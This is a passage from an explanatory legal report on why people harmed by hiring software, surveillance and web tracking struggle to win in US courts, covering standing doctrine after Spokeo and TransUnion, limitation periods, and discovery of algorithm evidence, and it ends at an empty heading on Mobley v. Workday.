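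New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The law preserves job candidates' rights to sue under other laws but does not entitle them to damages for a missing audit or notice.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). *Null Compliance* does not call the rest violators, because the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Job applicants, like other outsiders, therefore can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that ignores the law.

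State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit in December 2025 of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in that period. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring software, and operators failed to route three quarters of them to the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

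DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The 17 instances are not proven violations, and one company could account for more than one. But the law's vagueness alone cannot explain the difference between the two teams' counts of 1 and 17, since both applied the same rules to the same employers.

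Two complaints in two years are weak evidence of how many applicants had grounds for one. To complain about a missing notice, an applicant has to know that the employer uses the software, which is what the notice should disclose. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), when employers did not disclose their use of AI, applicants often did not know that software was screening them, and the department had trouble finding violations. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, which would help if the department starts looking for violations without waiting for complaints.

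Other states are adopting notice requirements. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in hiring, firing and certain other decisions. The requirement is part of the Illinois Human Rights Act, which individuals can enforce, so a missing notice could itself lead to a private claim. In June 2026, Illinois withdrew its draft rules on the content of the notices, Epstein Becker Green reports. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require notices that include the trade name of the software and the categories of data it analyzes. Such a notice would have given Kistler most of the information she says she lacked, though the company would still have to admit using the software.

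### Secret surveillance

People are least likely to find out about harm from government surveillance, because it depends on secrecy. When police tap a phone in an ordinary criminal investigation, the court must normally notify the person named in the order within 90 days after the tap ends, although a judge can postpone this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has no equivalent general rule. It requires the government to notify people if it intends to use the results against them in a legal proceeding, so those it watches but never prosecutes are usually not told.

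In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 of FISA, which was added in 2008. It allows the government to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and to collect their conversations with Americans in the process. The plaintiffs regularly talked to people the government was likely to target, and some had started flying abroad at their own expense to meet sources in person.

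The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing. An expected future injury had to be "certainly impending", and Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion listed what would have to happen first:

1. The government would decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would choose section 702 over its other legal powers.
3. The special court that oversees this surveillance would approve the procedures.
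4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would be on the conversations that the government picked up.

The majority thought this chain too speculative and held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely fear. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception highly likely given the government's motives and capacity, and pointed out that courts often act on a reasonable probability of future harm. The two sides disagreed about how much certainty to require from plaintiffs who could not find out whether the government had listened to them, since only the government knew.

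In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court majority rejected the concern that nobody could ever challenge section 702 surveillance, noting that the government would have to notify defendants before using such evidence in court. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence was derived from that surveillance. The Justice Department changed its practice later that year and gave the first such notice in October to Jamshid Muhtorov, a defendant in a terrorism case in Colorado.

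The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, found out by accident that it may have been wiretapped. In 2004, while the Treasury was deciding whether to list it as a supporter of terrorism, officials mistakenly gave its lawyers a classified document, which they took to show that the government had listened to their calls. In December 2005, the New York Times revealed a program of warrantless wiretapping, and the lawyers saw that their calls might have been part of it. The charity and two of its lawyers sued in February 2006, partly under section 1810 of FISA, which lets people under unlawful surveillance claim damages.

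The lawyers had read the document, but in 2007 a federal appeals court held that it was a state secret and that they could not rely on their memory of it either. The plaintiffs rebuilt their case from public material, including a speech in which an FBI official mentioned surveillance in the charity's investigation. In 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker found the government liable because it had produced no warrant. He awarded the two lawyers $20,400 each ($100 a day for 204 days), plus about $2.5 million for legal fees.

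The appeals court reversed the award in 2012, holding that section 1810 does not waive sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the US government only where Congress has agreed to it. Congress had expressly allowed suits against the United States over some misuses of FISA information, which suggested that it had deliberately left out suits over unlawful collection. The plaintiffs could in theory sue the officials responsible, but the court dismissed their claim against the FBI director because they had not alleged enough about his personal role.

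Walker's award appears to be the only one any court has made under section 1810, so nobody seems to have kept money under it. *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) made the task even harder for later plaintiffs. After an FBI informant went public, members of Muslim communities in southern California learned that the bureau had sent the informant into their mosques. The Supreme Court held in their case that FISA's procedure for judges to review surveillance records in private does not override the state secrets privilege. Walker had relied on the opposite view. At the minimum rate Congress set in 2024, the same 204 days would bring each person $204,000, but the larger sum does not remove the government's immunity or help anyone find out that they have a claim.

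### How deadlines run when the harm is hidden

A person who finds out late may have missed the deadline to sue. Some deadlines start when the violation happens, and others start when the victim discovers it or should have.

FCRA used to follow the stricter approach. In 1994, someone applied for credit using Adelaide Andrews's details, which a doctor's receptionist had copied. Andrews found out in May 1995, when she tried to refinance her home, and in October 1996 she sued the credit bureau TRW for giving out her report. In *TRW v. Andrews* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the two-year limit ran from each disclosure, so her claims over the earliest ones were too late, although she had not known about them. Congress responded in 2003 with the present rule, which counts the two years from discovery but bars suits more than five years after the violation. This works when a wrong entry turns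 up on a mortgage application, but an applicant who learns after six years that a vendor's hidden score was a consumer report can no longer sue.

Title VII is harder on people who do not know why an employer rejected them. The 180- or 300-day deadline for filing a charge normally runs from when applicants learn of the rejection, even if they do not suspect discrimination. In *Cada v. Baxter Healthcare* (1990), a federal appeals court said that the clock starts when a person discovers the injury, not when they discover that it was unlawful. Courts can extend the deadline for someone who, despite real diligence, could not get the information needed to see that they might have a claim. This exception fits cases involving hidden software fairly well in principle, but applicants would have to show what they did to investigate, and few people investigate a routine rejection email.

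Lilly Ledbetter's case shows how a late discovery can defeat a claim. She was a manager at a Goodyear tire plant, and near the end of her career she learned from an anonymous note that she earned less than men in the same job. A jury found in her favor, but in 2007 the Supreme Court held that she should have filed within 180 days of the decisions that set her pay. Congress changed the rule in 2009, so that each unequal paycheck now restarts the filing period. The change applies to pay, so it doesn't help an applicant who was never hired.

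Group litigation can allow some late claims to proceed. Under the federal age discrimination law, courts generally let people join a collective action based on another applicant's timely charge. The collective in *Mobley* reaches back to September 24, 2020, so an older applicant who was rejected in 2021 and suspected nothing until 2025 may still be able to join. Unlike members of an ordinary class action, however, these applicants have to opt in, so they must first hear about the case and realize that it concerns them.

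## Will a court hear the case if the only injury is the violation?

A person who learns of a violation in time, and knows which company committed it, still has to convince a federal court that it did them harm. Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words to require standing. Judge Jed Rakoff listed its three parts in the Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a ruling on website tracking by the federal appeals court for the western states:

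- Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a harm, or soon will, that is "particularized" (it affects the plaintiff personally) and "concrete" (it actually exists).
- Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
- Remedy: a ruling for the plaintiff would probably make up for the harm.

The plaintiff has to establish all three. Defendants cannot waive the requirement, so a judge who sees no injury must dismiss the case even if nobody objects. In *Popa*, only the shop that ran the website raised the issue, but the trial judge also dismissed the claims against its co-defendant, Microsoft.

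Causation and remedy are usually easy to show when a company breaks a privacy statute, because the company plainly did the scanning or recording and a court can order it to pay. Injury is harder to show. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not show that the government would listen to their calls. In the two FCRA cases that tightened the test for statutory rights, the question was whether a violation counted as an injury at all.

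### Spokeo and the false profile

Spokeo runs a "people search engine" that collects personal details from many databases and supplies them to users, including prospective employers, according to Justia's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo's profile of Thomas Robins, a 29-year-old from Virginia, described an affluent married man in his fifties with a graduate degree, all of which was false, Fortune (2016) reports. Robins argued that the errors hurt his job prospects, since employers might think him overqualified, or unwilling to move because of his family. He filed a class action alleging a willful breach of FCRA's accuracy rule, which carries statutory damages.

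The trial court dismissed the case for lack of injury. The Ninth Circuit revived it because Robins was asserting his own rights under the act, not other people's. In 2016 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside by six votes to two. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Ninth Circuit had shown the injury to be particularized but had not properly considered whether it was concrete. An intangible harm can be concrete, and judges should look to history and the judgment of Congress to decide whether it is. But a plaintiff does not automatically meet this requirement whenever a statute grants a right and authorizes a suit over it. A "bare procedural violation" is not enough, though a violation that creates a sufficient risk of real harm may be.

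The justices left it to the Ninth Circuit to apply this stricter test to Robins. In 2017 that court decided that he had standing, because spreading false information in a consumer report can itself be a concrete harm (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*).

Courts have struggled to apply the concrete-harm requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) contrasts two appeals over FCRA's five-digit limit for card numbers on receipts. One court held that printing ten digits caused no concrete harm, while another held that printing all 16 did. The results are compatible if the test is whether a thief could use the receipt, but the limit Congress set does not depend on that.

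### TransUnion and the terrorist alert

When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion. The report flagged him as a "potential match" for names on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, because his first and last names matched an entry on it. The dealer declined to sell him the car. When he asked TransUnion for his file, it sent him two mailings that he suspected were incomplete.

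Ramirez sued under FCRA on behalf of a class of 8,185 people who had received similar mailings in 2011. They claimed that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, had not sent them their complete files, and had omitted a required summary of their rights from one of the mailings. The jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total to $40 million.

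In June 2021 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that most of the class had no standing. According to Amy Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the 1,853 members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period at issue could sue over its lack of reasonable procedures. The other 6,332, about 77% of the class, could not, because the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files. Only Ramirez could sue over the mailings, since no other member had shown that they even opened theirs.

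Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked whether the plaintiffs' injury closely resembled a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. The nearest was damage to reputation from defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was misleading but not literally false, and Kavanaugh replied that a misleading label was close enough. But defamation also requires that the statement reach someone other than the victim, so he concluded that a wrong entry no third party sees has no close counterpart. He also concluded that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to let the whole class sue because TransUnion might have sent the reports out later. Congress can let people sue over a real harm that courts had not recognized before, but in Kavanaugh's view it cannot "enact an injury into existence".

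The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, which also had to reconsider whether a class action was suitable. If the sum per person had stayed the same, the 1,853 people would have received about $9 million of the $40 million.

Under *TransUnion*, a tenant whose screening report shows a stranger's eviction can sue in federal court once the landlord has received the report, but probably not while the error is only in the screening company's files. The outcome is harder to predict in Erin Kistler's suit against Eightfold over its hiring scores. If her allegations are right, Eightfold sent a score to PayPal, but a court might not treat a low score like a false statement because it is a judgment about a candidate. Her claim that she never received a copy of the report is closer to the mailing claims that failed in *TransUnion*, unless she can show that a copy would have let her correct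 something.

When a model works worse for a whole group, a plaintiff still has to show an injury of their own. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2022) gives the example of a police facial recognition system built on racially biased data, which could lead to more false arrests among minorities. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, could sue in 2021 for compensation and for changes to the city's use of the technology. A neighbor who only faced a higher risk of the same mistake would have had much more trouble suing. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the biased data has no direct legal remedy, because courts wait for a particular person to suffer a particular harm.

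### Who decides what counts as harm?

Kavanaugh defended the rule as a protection for the separation of powers. He argued that a court that rules on a violation that hurt nobody goes beyond the "cases" and "controversies" the Constitution assigns to it, and lets private plaintiffs take over the executive branch's decisions about when and how to enforce federal law. His example, which appears in JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, is a factory in Maine that pollutes in violation of a federal statute. A neighbor whose land is polluted can sue, but an unaffected resident of Hawaii cannot, even with Congress's permission, because otherwise "virtually any citizen" could sue over virtually any violation.

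The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that this rule is firmly rooted in the Constitution's original meaning. The Chamber represents businesses, the usual defendants in these suits, but the Institute's argument does not depend on that.

The factory example is a poor match for FCRA. The Hawaiian has no connection with the factory, while each of the 6,332 consumers had a file in their own name that linked them to a list of terrorists. Congress made a company that willfully breaks the act liable to the consumer concerned, rather than letting any citizen sue.

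Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, based his dissent on this difference, and the three liberal justices joined it. At the founding, he wrote, courts distinguished duties owed to the whole community from rights that belonged to an individual. A landowner could sue a trespasser without showing any damage. The same was true of rights that Congress had created. The first Congress let authors collect fixed sums from copyright infringers without showing a loss of money, much as FCRA lets consumers do. If a concrete loss is essential, part of copyright law is also in doubt, although Solove and Citron expect the Court would avoid that result.

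Justice Elena Kagan dissented separately. She accepted *Spokeo*'s rule that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, but thought it should almost never defeat a right that Congress had created. She called the majority's version of standing "a tool of judicial aggrandizement" because it let judges block a suit that Congress had expressly allowed.

Solove and Citron make the same criticism with more history. They point out that Congress gave consumers the right to sue under FCRA in exchange for severe limits on their privacy and defamation claims under state law. A court that removes the federal right without restoring the state claims leaves consumers worse off than Congress intended. They also object to the historical test. The majority counts invasion of privacy claims as traditional, although courts began to recognize them only after Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed them in an 1890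 article, and they were not widely accepted until the mid-twentieth century. One of these claims, intrusion upon seclusion, does not require the intruder to tell anyone what they saw, so Solove and Citron ask why a false credit file should have to reach a third party.

Their practical argument is that a wrong file can do damage before it leaves the credit bureau. Someone who knows their credit report lists them as a possible terrorist may put off applying for a loan or job until the bureau corrects it. That delay is a real loss, but the class had not proved it. Members who had not opened the mailings could hardly have changed their plans because of them. A plaintiff with evidence of a postponed application would have a stronger case.

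Both sides agree that the federal courts should not take over another branch's work, but disagree about which branch is at risk. The majority's concern is strongest for a law that lets anyone enforce a general duty, and weaker for FCRA and the privacy statutes, which give the right to sue to the person whose data the company mishandled.

Legislators can partly avoid this problem when they draft a law. The Congressional Research Service suggests limiting private suits to cases in which someone has misused or disclosed the plaintiff's information, as California's right to sue over data breaches does. Such suits would pass the standing test more often, but the limit would exclude people whose data a company collected illegally and never misused or disclosed.

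### How many privacy cases fail on injury?

In *Privacy as Pretense* (2023), Muhawe and Bashir made what they describe as the first comprehensive count. They searched federal court records from 2000 to 2020 for civil cases that mentioned privacy, standing, and some term for harm or data misuse, and found 3,155 opinions. They read the files and removed disputes that were not about individuals' personal information, such as public records requests and arguments over sealing documents. Two researchers then coded the remaining 1,753 cases.

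Muhawe and Bashir say in summary that close to 60% of the privacy cases heard in federal courts failed for lack of injury, but their results section supports a lower figure. Defendants challenged standing in 80% of the 1,753 cases, and the courts found no injury in 57.55% of those challenged. That is about 46% of all the cases, or roughly 800.

Even 46% is probably too high for privacy suits in general, because the search required the word "standing". An opinion often has no reason to use that word when nobody disputes the injury, and a suit that settles before any ruling produces no opinion. The 57.55% figure is still useful to a lawyer deciding whether to file, because it suggests that a plaintiff whose injury is in dispute is more likely to lose on that point than to win. It does not give the odds for someone who has just discovered a violation.

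The rate also depends heavily on the kind of harm. Courts found no standing in 32.79% of cases under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, compared with 62.90% of all others. These figures imply that telephone cases were about 18% of the total, so they noticeably lower the overall rate. A likely reason is that an unwanted call interrupts the person who receives it, which resembles older claims over nuisance or intrusion. Storing a fingerprint or sharing a browsing history does not disturb anyone in that way, and most cases of algorithmic harm are closer to this second group.

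District courts, where federal cases begin, found no standing in 54.71% of rulings before *Spokeo* and 62.50% afterward, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the comparison doesn't adjust for changes in the kinds of cases. There were at most 20 qualifying opinions a year up to 2010 and many more later, so a shift toward data breach suits, for instance, could explain part of the increase.

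The data stop at the end of 2020, six months before *TransUnion*. The Institute for Legal Reform counted more than 575 federal decisions that cited the case in its first year. Dismissal rates have probably risen since then, though lawyers may have stopped taking their weakest cases to federal court, which would hold the rates down.

### Clicks, carts and card numbers

Recent appeals have applied the test to ordinary website tracking. Many concern session-replay software, which records a visitor's mouse movements, clicks and typing so the site's owner can watch a reconstruction of the visit. Ashley Popa browsed for pet supplies on a site that used Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay product, and sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law, which gives injured people a private right of action.

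Rakoff compared Popa's complaint with two traditional privacy claims, intrusion upon seclusion and public disclosure of private facts. Both require something highly offensive, such as photographing a neighbor's bedroom through a telescope. Clarity had collected at most her preferences in pet products and the name of her street. The software had masked her house number and zip code. Rakoff likened this to a store clerk watching which aisles are popular. Popa argued that the Pennsylvania law protects privacy, so any breach of it must be a privacy injury. The court disagreed, holding that the common law contains separate privacy claims for particular kinds of harm and "no free-roaming privacy right".

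*Ninth Circuit Dismisses "Session Replay" Lawsuit*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the comparison with the clerk, who is unlikely to record a shopper's conversations with staff and other customers. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*, Popa's lawyers later argued that legislatures may ban eavesdropping whatever the topic of the conversation. This objection is serious because wiretap laws don't protect only sensitive conversations. A phone tap is illegal even if the callers discuss only dog food. After *TransUnion*, however, a plaintiff in federal court has to show more than an illegal recording.

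The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has decided several similar cases.

| Case | Date | What the software recorded | Did the plaintiffs have standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cook v. GameStop* | August 2025 | Mouse movements, clicks and items in a shopping cart | No |
| *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts* | 2026 | Browsing for pet stairs | No |
| *In re BPS Direct; Cabela's* | May 2026 | Browsing and, for two buyers, payment details | Only the two buyers |
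| *Smidga v. Spirit Airlines* | May 2026 | Clicks, typed text and location | No |

In *Cook*, the court found no concrete injury in tracking that recorded and disclosed nothing sensitive or personal (Maatman, Sheridan and Noelle, *What The Click?*, 2025). The two buyers in *BPS Direct* could continue because the software had allegedly captured their payment information at checkout (Duane Morris, *Third Circuit Draws a Standing Line in Session Replay Cases*, 2026). In *Smidga*, one plaintiff relied on CIPA, but the statute did not help because the information was anonymized (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Session Replay Code Class Action*, 2026).

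Standing therefore depends more on what the company's software recorded than on whether the company broke the wiretap law. Two customers of the same shop can suffer the same illegal interception, yet only one may have standing. This is a particular problem for class actions, because lawyers have to separate members who typed in a card number from those who only browsed.

Some claims over larger-scale tracking may still succeed. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit let users sue Facebook for following them across other websites after they had logged out and compiling their browsing histories into profiles. Rakoff thought parts of that reasoning had no support in *TransUnion*, but he did not overrule the decision, and he pointed out that Facebook tracked users on sites regardless of how sensitive the sites were. The *Popa* ruling also does not rule out cases about medical or financial information.

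Federal appeals courts also disagree about how closely a harm must match the older claim. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has required the harm to match each element of that claim. In a 2022 case, it found no injury because a debt collector had not made the plaintiff's information public. The Third Circuit asks only whether the kind of harm is similar, but it has acknowledged that the two approaches often overlap. Jim Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, thinks the Ninth Circuit has become slightly more restrictive than some other circuits.

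### Taking the case to a state court

Article III's standing rules bind only federal courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that state courts do not have to apply them, and Justice Thomas repeated the point in a footnote to his *TransUnion* dissent. FCRA lets consumers sue in state court, so *TransUnion* did not rule out a state suit by the 6,332 people it excluded for lack of standing. State courts can therefore be the only courts able to hear some claims under a federal statute.

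A federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing dismisses the case if the plaintiff filed it in federal court, normally without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. The plaintiff can then file again in state court if there is still time. If the plaintiff filed in state court and the defendant moved the case to federal court (called removal), the judge sends it back.

A defendant that moves a case to federal court can win there and then lose that victory because the plaintiff lacks standing. In another suit, Popa accused Harriet Carter Gifts and the marketing company NaviStone of tracking her while she shopped for pet stairs. Inside Class Actions' *Stand Aside* (2026) recounts that after the case reached federal court, the trial judge twice ruled for the companies without a trial, and Popa appealed each time. While the second appeal was pending, the Third Circuit decided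 *Cook*, and the parties conceded that she had suffered no injury that a federal court could recognize. Mealey's *Web Tracking Wiretap Case Remanded To State Court For Lack Of Standing* (2026) reports that the court then threw out the companies' victory and sent the wiretap claim back to state court.

A company that removes a case to federal court and then argues that the plaintiff was not hurt may therefore end up back in the state court it wanted to leave. If it instead says nothing about standing and wins on the law, an appeals court can raise the issue itself and throw out the win.

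State law then determines whether the plaintiff can continue. Illinois is the most favorable example for plaintiffs because its supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue under BIPA without showing any harm beyond the violation. In California, judges disagree about whether the wiretap law covers website tracking. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) describes two rulings from the Los Angeles Superior Court in late 2025. One judge let a pen-register claim against Variety proceed, while another dismissed a suit over tracking tools because the provisions involved were aimed at telephone-style surveillance. As described there, neither ruling depended on whether the plaintiff had suffered a concrete injury.

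Muhawe and Bashir cite a survey showing that state courts have developed their own standing requirements, some of which borrow from the federal test. Solove and Citron warn that federal standing rules tend to influence even judges who are not bound by them. A plaintiff without a concrete injury may therefore face a similar objection in some state courts.

Muhawe and Bashir found no research on how state courts resolve privacy cases, and they recommend tracking what plaintiffs do after a federal court dismisses their cases for lack of injury. Their figures show how often federal courts dismiss these cases, but not how many of the plaintiffs recover something elsewhere.

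## Can a plaintiff get evidence about the algorithm?

A plaintiff must show a harm to have standing. To win in state or federal court, they must also prove how the defendant's system caused that harm, and the defendant usually holds the records needed to prove it. Discovery is meant to solve this problem, and a judge can order a party to hand over records it has refused to produce.

A plaintiff reaches discovery only with a plausible complaint. A federal judge assumes the facts alleged in it are true, but dismisses the case if they don't support a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law. The federal rules then limit discovery to material that is relevant to a claim and proportional to the needs of the case. At both stages, the plaintiff has to make specific statements about a system they may never have seen.

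### Access requires facts, and facts require access

A plaintiff cannot justify a request for access to the system without facts about it, and cannot get those facts without access. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a Catch-22 in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They use "privatization of proof" for cases in which a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the other side cannot give.

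A clear example involves TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a criminal defendant in California asked for the program's source code in order to challenge its reliability. The defense had to understand the program to explain this request. The appeals court refused it, partly because a declaration filed for the defense showed a good grasp of the method, which patents and articles already described.

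A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defense there could point to FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented step that ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA data and overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in a different prosecution, so Pickett's lawyers relied on facts from someone else's case to justify their own request for code.

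*Pickett* is unusual. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings Cen and colleagues found in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code. The count covers only one product and one kind of access. It also comes from criminal justice, where disclosure rules are generally narrower than in civil suits and the software's developer is not a party to the case. A civil plaintiff suing the developer directly should obtain disclosure more often, though nobody has published a comparable count for civil suits.

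### How defendants resist

Defendants in civil cases use four main arguments, one of which is that a description of the method is enough. This argument succeeded in *Chubbs*, but it is weaker than it sounds because a program can implement a sound method badly. The developer still has to choose thresholds, clean the data and set parameters. Developers often support the description with their own validation studies. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that the prosecution relied on.

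Companies also object that the evidence would reveal trade secrets. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train the Llama models, and Meta said it withheld the mix of training data "for competitive reasons". A judge can often protect a secret by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see it. The objection therefore tends to make access slower and more expensive, even where it doesn't prevent it.

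A third defense is that a human made the decision. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, accuse State Farm of treating Black policyholders' claims with more suspicion. State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but argued that employees made the decisions case by case. If so, the tools matter less, and the plaintiffs may also lose their class action, because the Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that separate decisions by individual managers do not give a class enough in common. The argument can backfire, as it did in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. UnitedHealth said that its nH Predict software only guided decisions on care after a hospital stay. Patients' families replied that its policies promised decisions by physicians, and their contract claims survived.

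The last common objection is that disclosure would be too burdensome. In the *New York Times* copyright suit, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny copying each article, which OpenAI said amounted to nearly 500 million requests. The parties ended up with searches for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. That method misses paraphrases and short excerpts.

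The *Times* could prompt a public chatbot until it reproduced the newspaper's articles, then attach the results to its complaint. Few injured individuals can gather evidence this way. A rejected job applicant, for example, usually cannot run the employer's hiring software.

### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges settling these disputes. It relies on the idea that one kind of access can replace another. A plaintiff who is not allowed to see a model's internal workings might learn as much by running it on chosen inputs, given enough computing power and expert help.

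1. **Asymmetry.** The judge compares what each side has: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and software tools. The request fails if the plaintiff could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the defendant has.
2. **Justified access.** The judge works out the least access that would reproduce the basis of the claim. In a hiring case, this might be the ability to run the tool, information on how the employer used it and a sample of applications. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum.
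3. **Alternatives.** The defendant may offer something else, such as supervised testing, if it is equally useful for proving the point and has no worse a ratio. It may even keep the evidence secret and let the jury assume the worst.

The benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access, and the risk is the defendant's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the minimum in the hiring case would save the plaintiff $300,000 and expose the vendor to an expected loss of $100,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3. A request for the full source code, with a benefit of $800,000 and a risk of $400,000, would fail because its ratio is 2. A request for usage logs, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, would pass because its ratio is 4.

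Unlike *Chubbs*, the test guarantees some access to any plaintiff who passes the first step. Its calculation is weak because replacement cost is a poor guide to the value of evidence. A huge dataset is expensive to recreate even if it would prove little. Judges would also depend on the defendant for most of what they know about the risk, which brings back part of the original problem.

### Do plaintiffs with evidence win?

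*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries and on subjects from hiring to criminal sentencing. It counts a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the people affected, or a regulator's formal finding against the defendant.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success among resolved cases |
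|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: inputs, outputs, and either the logic or comparable cases | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial: outputs or overall patterns only | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access to evidence about the algorithm won 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 without any. The one success without access came when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were suits against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to legal immunity.

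The gap is very large, but it does not show that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim that it does. Lawyers turn away cases they don't expect to be able to prove. Judges are more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong, and a plaintiff who finds nothing incriminating may drop the suit. Each of these would produce a high success rate among cases with access even if the evidence changed no outcomes.

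The way cases were classified adds to the problem. One researcher classified every case, then repeated the work on 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same result for evidence access in 47. The researcher was consistent, but a second person might have classified the cases differently. In borderline cases, plaintiffs counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. This rule made strong cases more likely to end up in the access group.

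The sample of resolved cases without access is also very small, and one success in 11 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. The paper's main table has 8 failures with access and 10 without, but a second table has 7 and 12. Even if all 17 unresolved cases without access succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the success rate would still be slightly higher with access, at 72% compared with 64%.

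Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases in which plaintiffs had access to evidence about the algorithm, and they had access in every resolved case they brought. Outside the platform cases, people with private lawyers won all 17 cases with access and 1 of 8 without. The 93% success rate therefore mostly reflects litigants with far more resources than a rejected tenant.

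Stewart also found that explanations were no substitute for evidence. Four challengers received detailed reasons for a decision but no evidence to check them against, and all four lost. Stewart proposes a right to test the system before any lawsuit. A rejected applicant could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see how the score changes. In the paper's example, a 58-year-old raises a hiring score from 0.42 to 0.71, past the cutoff of 0.60, by changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. The test would give her a specific fact about the system, which plaintiffs usually lack at the start. A company could try to make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart would add unannounced audits by regulators.

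### Proving unequal results without intent

The 58-year-old's test would not show that anyone meant to exclude older people, but a disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity that disadvantages a protected group. An employer sued under Title VII can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with a smaller disparity. The defense is easier under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), because an employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age.

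Applicants need records to prove each element. They need selection rates by group to show the disparity, and details of the software to identify the practice. To prove causation, they have to separate the effect of the software from that of recruiters who may have ignored it. Intent requires evidence of what people knew and wanted, which is even harder to get from outside.

Older job applicants may also be barred from bringing disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the law allows these claims by employees but not by applicants. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing *Mobley v. Workday* in California, has decided that applicants can bring them, but a higher court could disagree.

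### Mobley v. Workday

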